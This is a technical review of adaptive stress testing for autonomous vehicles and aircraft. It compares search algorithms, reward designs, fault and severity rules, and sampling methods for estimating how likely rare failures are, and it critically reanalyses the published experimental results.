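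Large penalties for missing a failure can also steer deep reinforcement learning away from the most likely failure. The neural network chooses an average disturbance, the program samples around it, and training maximises the *expected* reward. With a penalty of at least 10,000, a 1 percent chance of a miss lowers the expected reward by at least 100 points, which is more than the likelihood penalty of most of the crosswalk paths described below. Training therefore favours average disturbances well inside the failing region, whereas the most likely failure usually lies on its edge. The effect fades if the sampling noise shrinks during training.

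If the bonus and penalty are too small, a safe run can score higher than a failure, as in the example with two gusts. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, say that testers generally set the failure bonus to zero, so only the penalty for miss distance can prevent this. Whether that penalty is large enough depends on the units. One NMAC that Lee and colleagues found had a density of $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$, or a log density of about −37. By comparison, two aircraft that pass 600 feet apart lose 600 points if the tester measures in feet, but only 0.1 in nautical miles.

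Moss and colleagues changed the reward when they tested software that predicts an aircraft's route from a list of waypoints. A failure is an error of more than 10 feet in the length of a turn. They add the log-likelihood to a term for the size of the error, and multiply the sum by 100 if the run fails. They wanted severe failures as well as likely ones, but this reward gives severity a very large weight. Doubling the error raises the reward as much as multiplying the path's probability density by $2^{100}$.

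The multiplier can also lower a failure's score, because the sum it multiplies may be negative. Suppose two runs both have a log-likelihood of −150. One fails with an error of 20 feet, which gives −81 before the multiplier and about −8,100 after it. The other has an error of 9 feet, which is not a failure, and scores −161, far higher than the failure. This problem does not arise when the error is large, as it was in the failures the search found.

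### The crosswalk experiment

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* ran two search algorithms on the same problems with the same score, $-\log(1+M)$. In these problems, a car with a target speed of 25 miles per hour approaches a crosswalk on an otherwise empty road. Its driving program treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a car to follow and ignores anyone who has not stepped off the kerb.

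At each step, the search controls six disturbances for each pedestrian: the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity, each in two directions. The disturbance model is a normal distribution centred on zero, with variances of 0.01 for lateral acceleration, 0.1 for longitudinal acceleration and 0.1 for sensor noise. On average, pedestrians therefore hold their course whatever the car does. These values were chosen to get pedestrians across the street with some sideways movement, and a more realistic model was left to future work.

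In the first scenario, one pedestrian starts 2 metres from the centre of the car's lane. In the second, the pedestrian starts 4 metres away. The third has two pedestrians, who start 2 and 5 metres away on opposite sides and walk towards each other. All walk at 1.4 metres per second.

| Scenario | Tree search | Tree search, noise set to zero | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one pedestrian, 2 m | −131 | −71 | −62 |
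| 2: one pedestrian, 4 m | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| 3: two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Tree search and deep reinforcement learning both found collisions in every scenario, but the "most likely" failure depended on which one the tester used. In the first scenario, tree search found a path in which the pedestrian almost stops and then turns hard into the car, while reinforcement learning found a smoother path with less acceleration.

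The second scenario is the most informative because its best score is known. A pedestrian who keeps walking from 4 metres away should be hit, so the most likely failure has no disturbances and scores 0. Deep reinforcement learning came close to this score, but tree search did not. Purely random disturbances lower the score by about 1.2 per step, so −38 is roughly the score that 32 steps of them would produce.

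The paper reports that tree search has trouble getting the sensor noise down to zero. This is probably because the search picks seeds for a random-number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. If each seed draws from the assumed normal distribution, only about one draw in 3,400 has all six parts close enough to zero to make $M$ less than 0.5, so the search has almost no chance of finding a path with dozens of such steps.

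The middle column of the table shows what tree search would have scored without the noise. Removing the noise narrows the gap a lot in the first scenario, but the car reacts to the noise, so the same path without it might not end in a collision. The score also penalizes small disturbances too heavily. A hundred steps at $M = 0.1$ lower the score by 9.5 points under $\log(1+M)$ but by only 0.5 under the correct penalty.

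None of these totals can be converted back into a likelihood. A score of −1.7 could come from one disturbance of about 4.5 standard deviations or from seventeen tiny ones, and the second path would have about 20,000 times the probability density of the first. Determining which algorithm found the more likely failure would require rescoring the paths with $M^2/2$.

The paper reports that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1 percent as many simulator steps as tree search, which is true in the first and third scenarios. In the second, it needed 43 percent as many (800,000 against 1.85 million). The tree search figures are averages over 100 runs, multiplied by 100 to allow for repeated runs, so a single run in the second scenario needed only about 18,500 steps on average to find a collision.

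### What tree search guarantees

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried, returns more often to the promising branches, and chooses the rest of each run's disturbances at random. Lee and colleagues use a version that adds new branches gradually, and they cite a proof that it converges to the best solution as the number of iterations approaches infinity. Their program saves the best path found, so continuing the search never makes the result worse. There is no guarantee of how close the result is to the best solution after a given number of iterations.

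Their own settings suggest that a search can stop far short of the limit. They ran 3,000 iterations of up to 50 steps each to find encounters in which a new collision-avoidance system fails and its predecessor does not. With their branching rule, the tree tries about 450 different first disturbances and visits each fewer than seven times on average. Outside the favoured branches, the search chooses disturbances deliberately for only the first few steps and picks the rest at random.

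Tree search is still far better than random simulation at finding failures. Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same computing time on 100 aircraft encounters. Tree search found more NMACs the longer it ran, and random simulation found none. In the flight-management test, Moss and colleagues found 4,394 failures in 5,000 runs with tree search, compared with 5 with random simulation.

Finding the *likeliest* failure is much harder. The failures in the flight-management test were on average about 13 times as likely as those from random simulation, which sounds like a lot but isn't. Each path had 12 waypoints with four random quantities each, or 48 in all. Many failures came from two waypoints that nearly coincided, which ties down only a few of the 48. Setting the others to their averages would make a typical path around ten billion times denser, if it still failed. (The best single path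 may have done much better than the average.)

### Later solvers

Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, replaced the original neural network with a recurrent one, which carries a memory from step to step and so doesn't need to see the simulator's internal state. They trained one version separately for each starting position and speed, and another on the whole range at once. They then compared the solvers at 32 starting points, using the penalty $M$:

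| Solver | Collisions found, out of 32 | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | −193 | −146 |
| Original deep reinforcement learning | 29 | −230 | −139 |
| Recurrent, one start at a time | 30 | −236 | −126 |
| Recurrent, all starts together | 25 | −148 | −99 |

The last solver found much more likely collisions but found none from seven of the starting points. When it could choose any start within the region around each point, it found a collision in all 32 regions, and its best score improved to −92. The most likely failure found so far therefore changed with each new solver, and nothing in the results indicates that −92 is the best possible score.

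When disturbances with six normally distributed parts are drawn at random, $M$ averages 2.35, so 50 random steps score about −118. The runs had at most 50 steps, so the average "most likely failure" from every solver in the table was less likely, by this score, than an ordinary random run. Some of the difference comes from the disturbances needed to cause a collision, but much of it is probably noise that the solvers never learned to remove.

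Koren and Kochenderfer later tested Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores the situations it has reached, returns to promising ones by replaying the same disturbances, and explores from there. In their easy scenario, average behaviour leads to a collision, so the best possible score is known to be 0. Go-Explore, tree search and deep reinforcement learning all found collisions quickly, but even the best score, from deep reinforcement learning, was not close to 0.

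They then added a second stage, the backward algorithm, which starts from a known failure and trains a network on the last step alone, then on the last two, and so on back to the beginning. This brought tree search and deep reinforcement learning very close to 0. Go-Explore improved too but still did worse than deep reinforcement learning on its own. The second stage used batches ten times as large as the first, so some of the improvement may come from more simulation.

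The harder scenarios show that a search finding no failures can be weak evidence of safety. With the pedestrian 6 metres away and no distance heuristic, deep reinforcement learning found no collision, although tree search and Go-Explore did. When the time steps were halved in length and doubled in number, tree search failed as well, even though the street, the car and the pedestrian's starting point had not changed. Only Go-Explore still found a collision. A tester who had run only tree search at the finer time step might have concluded that the car was safe.

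These experiments support a modest use of AST. It finds failures that random testing misses, and in a simple problem, a second stage of refinement can bring it close to the most likely failure. For more complicated problems, it is safer to call the result the most likely failure found so far. Testers can gain some confidence in the result by running several solvers from different random seeds and rescoring all the paths with the true log-density.

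All of these comparisons change the solver and keep some form of likelihood term, so they can't show how much the term contributes. To measure that, a tester would run the same solver with and without the term, for the same number of simulations, and score both sets of failures under the same disturbance model. Replaying both sets on a physical vehicle would be a tougher test. If the failures found without the term recurred as often as those found with it, the term would have added little, at least for that vehicle and that disturbance model.

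## Experiments on fault, variety and severity

Even the true most likely failure can be useless to an engineer if the car could not have avoided it. In 2019, Corso and colleagues extended the crosswalk experiment to two cars and two pedestrians, and the search kept finding such unavoidable failures when it used the standard reward. They tried two changes to the reward, one that favours variety and one that counts only collisions in which the car drove badly.

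### A reward for variety

In the extended experiment, two cars follow each other along a single lane towards a crosswalk, the leader at 11.1 metres per second and the follower at 12.5. Two pedestrians set out from opposite sides at a slow 0.5 metres per second. A run fails if the lead car comes within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car, regardless of which of them was moving.

Corso and colleagues had tree search return the 25 failures with the highest scores. Under the standard reward, a pedestrian caused all 25. Typically the lead car stops well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walks up to it.

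They then added a bonus for dissimilar paths. The program cuts each path into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment, and averages the distances between matching centres. The further a new failure lies from the best ones found so far, the larger its bonus. After the same number of iterations, the results were more varied:

| Cause of the failure | Standard reward | Dissimilarity reward |
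|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

An engineer could work on the ten new failures. They also show that the 25 original failures did not represent all the others, since the simulator contained at least two more failure mechanisms. The counts of 15, 4 and 6 are not estimates of how often each kind of failure occurs, because the search picked these paths for their differences.

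The standard search may have reached the other kinds of failure but discarded them. It kept only its top 25 paths, and near-copies of the best one could have filled all 25 places. If so, testers could have found the other kinds by grouping the failures before ranking them, without changing the reward.

The dissimilarity bonus also has a drawback. Failures no longer receive equal bonuses, so the search no longer ranks them by likelihood alone. The tester has to decide how many metres of difference make up for a less likely disturbance. Distance on the map is also only a rough guide to mechanism. A pedestrian who walks into a stopped car from the left follows a very different path from one who does so from the right, but an engineer would consider them the same failure. This may be why pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25.

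### A rule about fault

Corso and colleagues also redefined failure. They went back to a single pedestrian, searched with deep reinforcement learning, and counted a collision as a failure only if the car had violated Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone obeyed them.

RSS starts from a safe distance. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, it is

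$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

where $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the most the car may accelerate during that time, and $b$ is how hard it must brake afterwards. A similar formula covers sideways distance. The situation is dangerous when both distances are too short, and the car's duty then depends on which became too short last. If the car closes in on someone already in its path, it must brake. If someone closes in from the side, the car only has to avoid drifting towards them.

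The program computes the share of time steps in which the car broke these rules, and a collision counts as a failure only if that share exceeds a threshold. The likelihood penalty stays the same. (For other runs, the published formula lowers the reward as the share of improper driving rises. This is the reverse of what the explanation calls for and presumably a misprint.)

Corso and colleagues drew 1,000 disturbance sequences from the search trained on each reward and examined the collisions. With the standard reward, the car had usually done nothing wrong. In one example, it slowed down and a pedestrian walked into its side. With the fault rule, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor errors caused the car to fail to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

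Some of this improvement was inevitable because the experiment measured the same outcome that the new reward favored. The experiment still shows that the simulator contained collisions that were the car's fault, and that a search with a likelihood penalty could find them. Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes to future work.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

A designer may learn nothing from an unavoidable collision, even if it is common. Suppose that in 90 of every 100 collisions in service, someone runs into the car while it is stationary, and in the other 10 the car brakes too late. The first kind would be representative, so AST should return it, and an insurer would want to know about it. The engineer who writes the braking software would learn more from the second kind.

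However, the pedestrian in this experiment probably does not behave like a real one. The disturbance model ignores whether a car is in the way, so it assigns the same probability to walking into a stopped car as to making the same movements on an empty road. Real pedestrians mostly look where they are going. A disturbance model that reflected this would make these paths much less likely, without any rule about fault.

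Defenders of the likelihood criterion can also reply that the testers defined failure badly. AST looks for the most likely failure under the tester's definition, and the half-metre rule counted harmless encounters as failures. The fault experiment supports this reply, since Corso and colleagues changed which events counted as failures, kept the likelihood penalty, and no longer got collisions in which the vehicle was blameless.

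The reply is good, but it lets the tester's expectations strongly influence what the search finds. Corso and colleagues set the required braking to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity and the response time to zero, because their simulated car has no built-in delay. At 11.2 metres per second, the safe distance is then 9.1 metres. A response time of half a second would raise it to 15.7 metres. A car that keeps its speed when a pedestrian in its path is 12 metres away therefore drives properly if the response time is set to zero, but improperly if it is set to half a second. Corso and colleagues warn that industrial users should choose these numbers carefully, because they affect which types of failure AST finds.

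Rules can also differ on who is at fault in the case that prompted the change. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, normally treats a car as not at fault if it is stationary when another road user hits it. But it always treats the car as at fault for contact with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, even if the pedestrian walks into a stopped car.

A rule for deciding whether a collision was avoidable can classify a crash as unavoidable just because the car was going faster, which testers may not notice. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses language models to write crash scenarios for a simulated car. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the two seconds before impact, the car had either 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. Suppose a car drives at constant speed into a stationary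 obstacle, with no room to swerve. At 20 metres per second, it is 40 metres away two seconds before impact and needs 32 metres to stop, so the collision counts as avoidable. At 30 metres per second, it is 60 metres away and needs 71, so the collision counts as unavoidable.

Ghazal and colleagues say that they chose these thresholds themselves and that the measure is only weak evidence of a correctable fault. In their tests of the same controller, 40 percent of collisions were avoidable under one speed policy and 80 percent under another.

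A fault rule can also hide a real defect. If a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there and the car behind hits it, many rules blame the car behind. In *Fractional Collisions*, Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) avoid this by identifying which road user initiated the conflict with surprising behaviour, separately from legal blame. A car that brakes for no reason is then the initiator. Roy-Singh and colleagues work at Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles and has an interest in finding this kind of defect.

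Testers can instead restrict how other road users behave. In their 2021 survey of validation methods, Corso and colleagues describe searches that penalise disturbances in which other drivers break traffic laws. This removes many unfair tests, but it also removes any test of how the car copes with people who break the law, whom it will often meet on public roads.

### Human judgements of danger

Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, give human judgement an even larger role. They tested a driving program on a simulated three-lane highway, where the search controls the eight nearest vehicles. Each vehicle can change lanes, speed up, brake or carry on. They dropped the likelihood term because these choices are discrete and depend on one another, which left no good way to say how probable they are.

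In its place they used a neural network trained on individual moments from simulated runs that people had labeled dangerous or safe. At each step, the search earns a reward for the danger the network predicts. When the network is unsure, the reward depends more on the distance to the vehicle ahead.

Du and Driggs-Campbell compared this with a search that used the distance measure alone, and judged both by how often the car broke the RSS rules. The median share of improper driving rose from 21 to 32 percent in one of two starting arrangements, and also rose in the other. This is better evidence than a score on the human labels would be, because the search had no direct reward for breaking RSS rules.

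Du and Driggs-Campbell also tried to find dangerous moments without human labels, using the driving program's own estimates of how well each action would turn out. They counted a moment as critical if the estimate for the best action was much higher than the average. This barely helped, and their explanation is convincing. A car driving safely between two others has one good action and several terrible ones, so the method marks the moment as critical although nothing is wrong. It also misses the moments just before an unavoidable crash, because all actions then look equally bad.

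The experiment compared only searches without a likelihood term, so it can't show whether human labels work better than likelihood. The failures it found may occur only when eight drivers act together in a way that almost never happens. Engineers can learn from these failures how the program can misbehave, but not how often it will.

### How often the tested car is to blame

Many test methods, not just AST, produce crashes that are not the tested system's fault. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this "false rejection", meaning that a system fails a test it could not have passed. In the counts they collected from earlier studies, other vehicles caused 151 of the 192 accidents generated by the tool AV-Fuzzer, 10 of the 31 generated by DriveFuzz, and all 1,109 generated by a method that placed vehicles at random and drove them at constant speed.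 These figures show that a raw count of crashes can be almost meaningless, but they can't be used to rank the tools, which tested different driving programs.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, made a more direct comparison. They replayed each generated crash with the attacking vehicle on the same path, but replaced the tested car's response with a careful reference driver's. If the reference driver avoided a collision, they attributed the crash to the tested car. They used three reference drivers: one from a United Nations regulation, one from Japanese guidelines and one based on RSS.

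| Crash generator | Avoided by UN driver | Avoided by Japanese driver | Avoided by RSS driver | Time steps with implausible motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| CARS (Xiao and colleagues) | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

The choice of reference driver matters, though much less than the choice of generator. All three reference drivers avoided 73.8 percent of the CARS crashes, and only 2.2 percent were unavoidable for all three. The reference drivers can brake but not steer, which may explain why the share avoided by the UN driver falls to 57.5 percent at roundabouts. The study also covers only vehicles, so its results can't be used to judge whether a car should have avoided hitting a pedestrian.

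The last column of the table offers some support for AST's basic idea. CARS produced the most crashes that a careful driver would have avoided, although its published training reward has terms for approaching and hitting the tested car but none for fault. Its attackers also moved far more plausibly than those of the other methods. When Xiao and colleagues gave CARS a simpler model of the attacker's motion, implausible steps rose to 27.4 percent and the share of crashes that the UN driver would have avoided fell to 45.2 percent. Weighting disturbances by likelihood should therefore remove many crashes that are not the tested car's fault, provided that those crashes depend on absurd manoeuvres.

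### Weighing harm

A car that isn't to blame for a collision can still reduce the harm. If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres in front of a car travelling at 11.2 metres per second, the car can't avoid the collision because it needs 9.1 metres to stop. Under the RSS rules that Corso and colleagues used, it doesn't have to brake. But if it brakes at once, it hits the pedestrian at about 4 metres per second instead of 11.2. A test that discards unavoidable collisions would miss this difference between a car that brakes and one that doesn't.

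The standard AST reward misses it too, since it treats all failures as equally bad. The simplest remedy is to multiply each failure's probability by its harm, which can reverse the order:

| Failure | Probability per run | Harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed bump | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Full-speed impact | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 0.005 |

AST would return the bump because it is ten times as likely as the impact. If we multiply likelihood by harm, the impact scores five times as high as the bump. But if the impact were only eight times as harmful as the bump, the bump would rank first, so an inaccurate estimate of harm can produce the wrong ranking.

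AST needs only a small change to search for the largest product of probability and harm. The tester replaces the fixed bonus for failure with the logarithm of the harm. The bump then scores ln 0.001 + ln 1 = −6.91, and the impact scores ln 0.0001 + ln 50 = −5.30. Adding the harm itself would give severity far too much weight, as the reward in the flight-management test did. Even with the logarithmic bonus, the search compares single paths, not whole groups of failures.

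Researchers usually measure the harm of a crash by speed. *CCFM* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic scenarios, combines the relative speed at impact with the collision rate in a single score. The collision rate comes from scenarios designed to cause crashes, so the score doesn't measure risk on the road.

Roy-Singh and colleagues come closer to measuring that risk. They start from conflicts recorded on the road, simulate how the other person might react, and weight each outcome by its probability. In one example, a cyclist rides out in front of a car. Depending on how quickly the driver reacts, there is a 20 percent chance of injury, a 30 percent chance of property damage and a 50 percent chance of no collision, so the conflict counts as 0.2 of an injury collision and 0.3 of a damage collision. For crashes between vehicles, they set the threshold between damage and injury at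 a change in speed of 6 miles per hour. Over 250,000 miles of recorded driving, the conflicts that Nuro's software initiated added up to 0.4 injury collisions and 1.7 damage collisions. These totals relate to a known amount of driving, unlike the density of an AST path.

Weighting failures by harm can also change which tests to run when the number of trials is limited. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, replayed 824 recorded trials of a language model that handles airline bookings. They gave each task an impact score, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action, and added up the scores of the failures found. With 50 trials, choosing tasks by failure rate alone recovered 67 percent of the highest possible total, while choosing them by failure rate times impact recovered 82 percent. The second method had a natural advantage because the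 impact scores were also used to measure the result, and its lead disappeared when the limit was raised to include most of the trials.

*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* uses AST to collect failures of three simulated drivers in six traffic situations and measures each failure's severity by the closing speed at impact. A simple driver that follows the car ahead failed in 88 percent of runs, with an average severity of 1.05 per failure. A driver that plans its movements in advance failed in only 33 percent, but with an average severity of 2.46. The study's combined risk score gives extra weight to how easily and how often a driver fails, and it rates the planning driver as much safer (39 against 74). Multiplying failure rate by average severity in each situation and averaging over the six reverses the ranking, giving about 0.97 for the planning driver and 0.91 for the simple one.

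The study also uses two measures from finance that focus on the worst failures. Value at risk is the severity that only a chosen share of failures exceed, such as the worst 5 percent. Conditional value at risk is the average severity within that worst share. In the bump-and-impact example, one failure in eleven is a full-speed impact, so both measures equal 50. They would still equal 50 if both kinds of failure became a thousand times rarer, because they are calculated only from cases where the system fails.

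These measures also depend on which failures the tester includes. If a search returned 25 near-copies of the bump, as the standard reward returned 25 pedestrian-induced failures, both measures would equal 1 and the assessment would no longer include the impact.

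## Experiments that measure the probability of whole failure modes

If a simulator is fast enough to run millions of times, a tester can measure how much of the failure probability comes from failures similar to the one AST returns. Failures from random runs are a fair sample of the failure distribution, so if 600 out of a thousand share a mechanism with AST's path, that failure mode accounts for about 60 percent of the failure probability.

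### AST against a thousand random failures

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues came close to running this test in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024). They collected 1,000 random failures for each of five problems. The hardest was a simulated lunar lander with noisy readings of its position and tilt. The lander misses its landing pad about six times in ten million, so collecting its failures took 2 billion simulations, or 520 days on one processor core.

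They then trained AST and a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, using the same number of simulations for each. The diffusion model generates whole sequences of disturbances. After each round, the program keeps the sequences that came closest to failure, retrains the model on them and generates more, until the model mostly produces failures.

Coverage and density compare a method's paths with the random failures. Both use a neighbourhood around each random failure that extends to its fifth-nearest neighbour. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one path from the method under test. Density is higher when a method's paths fall where random failures are common.

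| Problem | Method | Runs that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | AST | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Lunar lander | Diffusion model | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | AST | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Diffusion model | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |

AST made the lander fail more often than the diffusion model did, but its failures resembled only about 3 percent of the random ones. This low coverage is partly inevitable, because AST searches for one path, and a thousand near-copies of that path can't cover many different failures.

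Coverage is also a poor measure of how many failure modes a method has found. Delecki and colleagues looked for separate groups of disturbances and found them in the lander and an inverted pendulum, but not in the F-16's ground-avoidance autopilot. If the F-16 really has only one failure mode, AST could have found all of it and still scored 0.002. (The F-16 result also varied enormously between the five training runs. The spread is about what two runs that nearly always caused a crash and three that almost never did would produce.)

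The simplest of the five problems can be solved exactly. It has two standard normal disturbances, and a failure occurs when the second is at least 3 and the first is either at least 3 or at most −3. The two failure regions are mirror images, so each holds half the failure probability, and a search that converges on one of them misses the other half.

### Resampling around an AST path

Random sampling is impractical for systems that fail once in a trillion runs. Lipkis and Agogino, who object to reading AST's densities as risk, use the AST path to make such failures frequent enough to count.

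Their 2023 method is a form of importance sampling. At each step of a new run, the program draws a disturbance from the disturbance model. It then adds the AST path's disturbance for that step with 95 percent probability, and otherwise leaves the draw unchanged. The run therefore tends to stay near the AST path while varying as much as an ordinary run. The program then weights the failing runs and averages the weights, as in the example with two gusts.

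For the system that fails when a standard normal disturbance exceeds 3, AST returns 3, and half the runs sampled around 3 fail. Without the unshifted draws, a failure at 3 has a weight of 0.011 and one at 4 has a weight of 0.00055. Averaging the failures' weights over all runs, with zero for runs that don't fail, gives the correct failure probability of 0.00135.

The unshifted draws are meant to keep the weights from becoming extreme, but they can also find failures that AST missed. In the earlier example with a band and a tail, AST returns only the band, which holds 6 percent of the failure probability. Ten million resampled runs would include about 340 failures from the tail, each with a weight of about 20, which would recover the other 94 percent.

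This protection disappears on long paths, because the program decides separately at each step whether to shift the disturbance. Over ten steps, the chance that it shifts none of them is $0.05^{10}$, about one in ten trillion. If it decided once per run instead, it would shift no disturbances in 5 percent of runs.

Lipkis and Agogino can combine several AST paths by choosing one at random for each run. To handle runs that start in different places, they train a failure policy, which takes the current state and returns the disturbance most likely to lead to a failure. A policy can represent several failure modes, but from any single starting point it follows only the most likely mode.

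They tested the policy on a small aircraft that drifts in gusty wind and takes no corrective action. It starts near the runway's centreline, with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, and each of ten gusts moves it sideways with a standard deviation of 0.03. It fails if it lands more than 1 unit to either side. A formula gives the exact failure probability, so the estimate has something to answer to:

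| | |
|---|---|
| Training runs | 25,000 |
| Resampled runs | 10 million |
| Estimated failure probability | $3.253 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| True failure probability | $4.023 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Error | 19% too low |
| Reported standard deviation of the estimate | $1.378 \times 10^{-13}$ |

Random sampling would need about 2.5 trillion runs to see a single failure.

The good agreement is probably partly luck. The method alters the gusts but draws the starting position from its ordinary distribution. In this problem, about half of all failures begin at least 0.54 units (5.4 standard deviations) from the centreline, and 10 million ordinary draws would include fewer than one such start on average. Even with perfect resampling of the gusts, the true standard deviation of the estimate would be about three times the failure probability. The reported figure is far lower because it is calculated only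 from the runs that took place, which are unlikely to include these rare starts. Altering and reweighting the starting positions as well would fix this.

Lipkis and Agogino warn that the error is large, but they misstate what it implies. They say there is a nearly 50 percent chance that the failure probability is arbitrarily low, because zero lies within three standard deviations of the estimate. Taken at face value, their figures put the estimate 2.4 standard deviations above zero, which makes that chance about 1 percent.

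They also report that poorly trained policies consistently produce estimates that are too low, and that the estimates get worse on long paths. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to the output of language models, describes the same general problem. If the altered sampling rarely reaches some of the likely failures, those failures get enormous weights when they appear, and the estimate can collapse even though failures have become common in the samples.

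Lipkis and Agogino suggest doing a batch of ordinary random runs alongside the resampling to get an upper limit on the failure probability. If 10 million such runs produce no failures, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the probability is below about 3 in 10 million, however many failure modes the search has missed. This limit is very loose, about 750,000 times the true probability in the landing problem.

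### A Markov chain that starts from an AST path

In 2025, Lipkis and Agogino, in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, replaced importance sampling with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. The walk moves from one failing path to another:

1. Start from the AST path.
2. Add a random change to all its disturbances and run the simulator.
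3. If the new path is safe, stay at the old one.
4. If it fails and is more probable, move to it. If it fails and is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities.
5. Record the current path and repeat from step 2.

In the long run, the recorded paths are a sample from the failure distribution. A chain that starts at a very improbable failure can take a long time to reach the probable ones, and starting near the peak of the distribution avoids most of that delay.

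The chain shows how failures are distributed but not how often they happen, because every path it records is a failure. To get the probability, Lipkis and Agogino use path sampling, a technique from physics. They define a series of distributions that runs from ordinary behaviour to certain failure:

$$q_\theta(x) = p(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\beta\, d(x)}{\ln\theta}\right)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the density of a path under the disturbance model, $d(x)$ is how close the path came to failure, with zero for a failure, and $\beta$ sets the scale. When $\theta$ is close to 0, the exponential is close to 1 and the formula gives ordinary runs. As $\theta$ approaches 1, the exponential goes to zero for every safe path and only failures remain. The total of $q_\theta$ over all paths therefore falls from 1 to the failure probability $\mu$. Adding up its rate of change along the way gives

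$$\ln \mu = -\int_0^1 \frac{\beta\,\bar d_\theta}{\theta\,(\ln\theta)^2}\,d\theta$$

where $\bar d_\theta$ is the average miss distance at that value of $\theta$. The program draws values of $\theta$ at random and runs a separate chain for each to measure this average. It estimates the logarithm directly, which suits very small probabilities.

The test problem is a drone that has lost control of its altitude. It drifts up or down at each of five steps, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and fails if it drops more than 15 metres. AST used tree search for 100,000 runs. The program then ran 10,000 chains of 1,000 steps each, or 10 million runs. It estimated the logarithm of the failure probability as −25.480, with a standard deviation of 0.575. The true value is −25.343. The estimated probability was therefore $8.6 \times 10^{-12}$, which is 13 percent below the true probability of $9.9 \times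 10^{-12}$.

Over 1,000 repetitions with different random seeds, the estimated logarithm was biased in the other direction, averaging about 0.7 standard deviations too high. At the standard deviation of the first run, a typical probability estimate would be roughly 50 percent too high, which is still good for an event this rare. Lipkis and Agogino do not identify the cause. One likely cause is that every chain starts at the AST path, whose miss distance is zero, so its first steps pull the average miss distance down. Discarding those steps would show whether this is right.

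The drone can fail in only one direction, so the test doesn't show what happens when AST misses a mode. In the landing problem, a chain that started among failures on the left could reach those on the right only by jumping across all the safe paths in one step.

A second test used a multirotor that must hover inside a square. Its controller contains a deliberate sign error that switches off position control along the square's diagonals. AST found these diagonal corridors in about 10,000 runs, and the chains then produced a large set of failures, while 10 million random runs produced none. Lipkis and Agogino give no failure probability for this system. By symmetry, the four corners should have equal shares of the failures, but they note that some asymmetry from the AST policy remains in the chains' output.

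### One fitted model for three tasks

If there are few inputs, a tester can map the failing region instead of searching for paths through it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts whether an untested input will cause a failure and how uncertain that prediction is. The paper uses this model to find failures, identify the most likely one and estimate the total failure probability.

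Each round adds three tests. One explores where the model's predictions are uncertain, one refines the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one is sampled from the predicted failures in proportion to their probability. At the end, the program evaluates the fitted model on a fine grid, which takes almost no computation compared with running the simulator.

On three artificial problems with known answers, 999 tests gave estimates within 1 percent of the true failure probability. A more revealing experiment used 90 tests on a problem with two square failing regions, one less likely than the other, and switched the three rules on and off:

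| Rule for choosing tests | Tests that failed | Average error in failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explore uncertain inputs | 4% | 4% |
| Refine the boundary | 41% | 94% |
| Sample predicted failures | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Exploration alone found very few failures but estimated the failure probability accurately. Boundary refinement alone found ten times as many failures, but its estimate was almost completely wrong, probably because it kept working on the less likely square. A method's failure rate therefore doesn't indicate how well it has covered the failures, although AST papers often report high failure rates as a success.

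Moss and colleagues then tested a neural network that the company Xwing was developing for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The network finds runways in camera images. A flight simulator generated the images, and the two inputs were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. A test failed if the network missed the runway in the image. Of 999 tests, 571 failed, whereas random sampling would have found about 6 failures. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, and the estimate had stabilized after a little over 400 tests.

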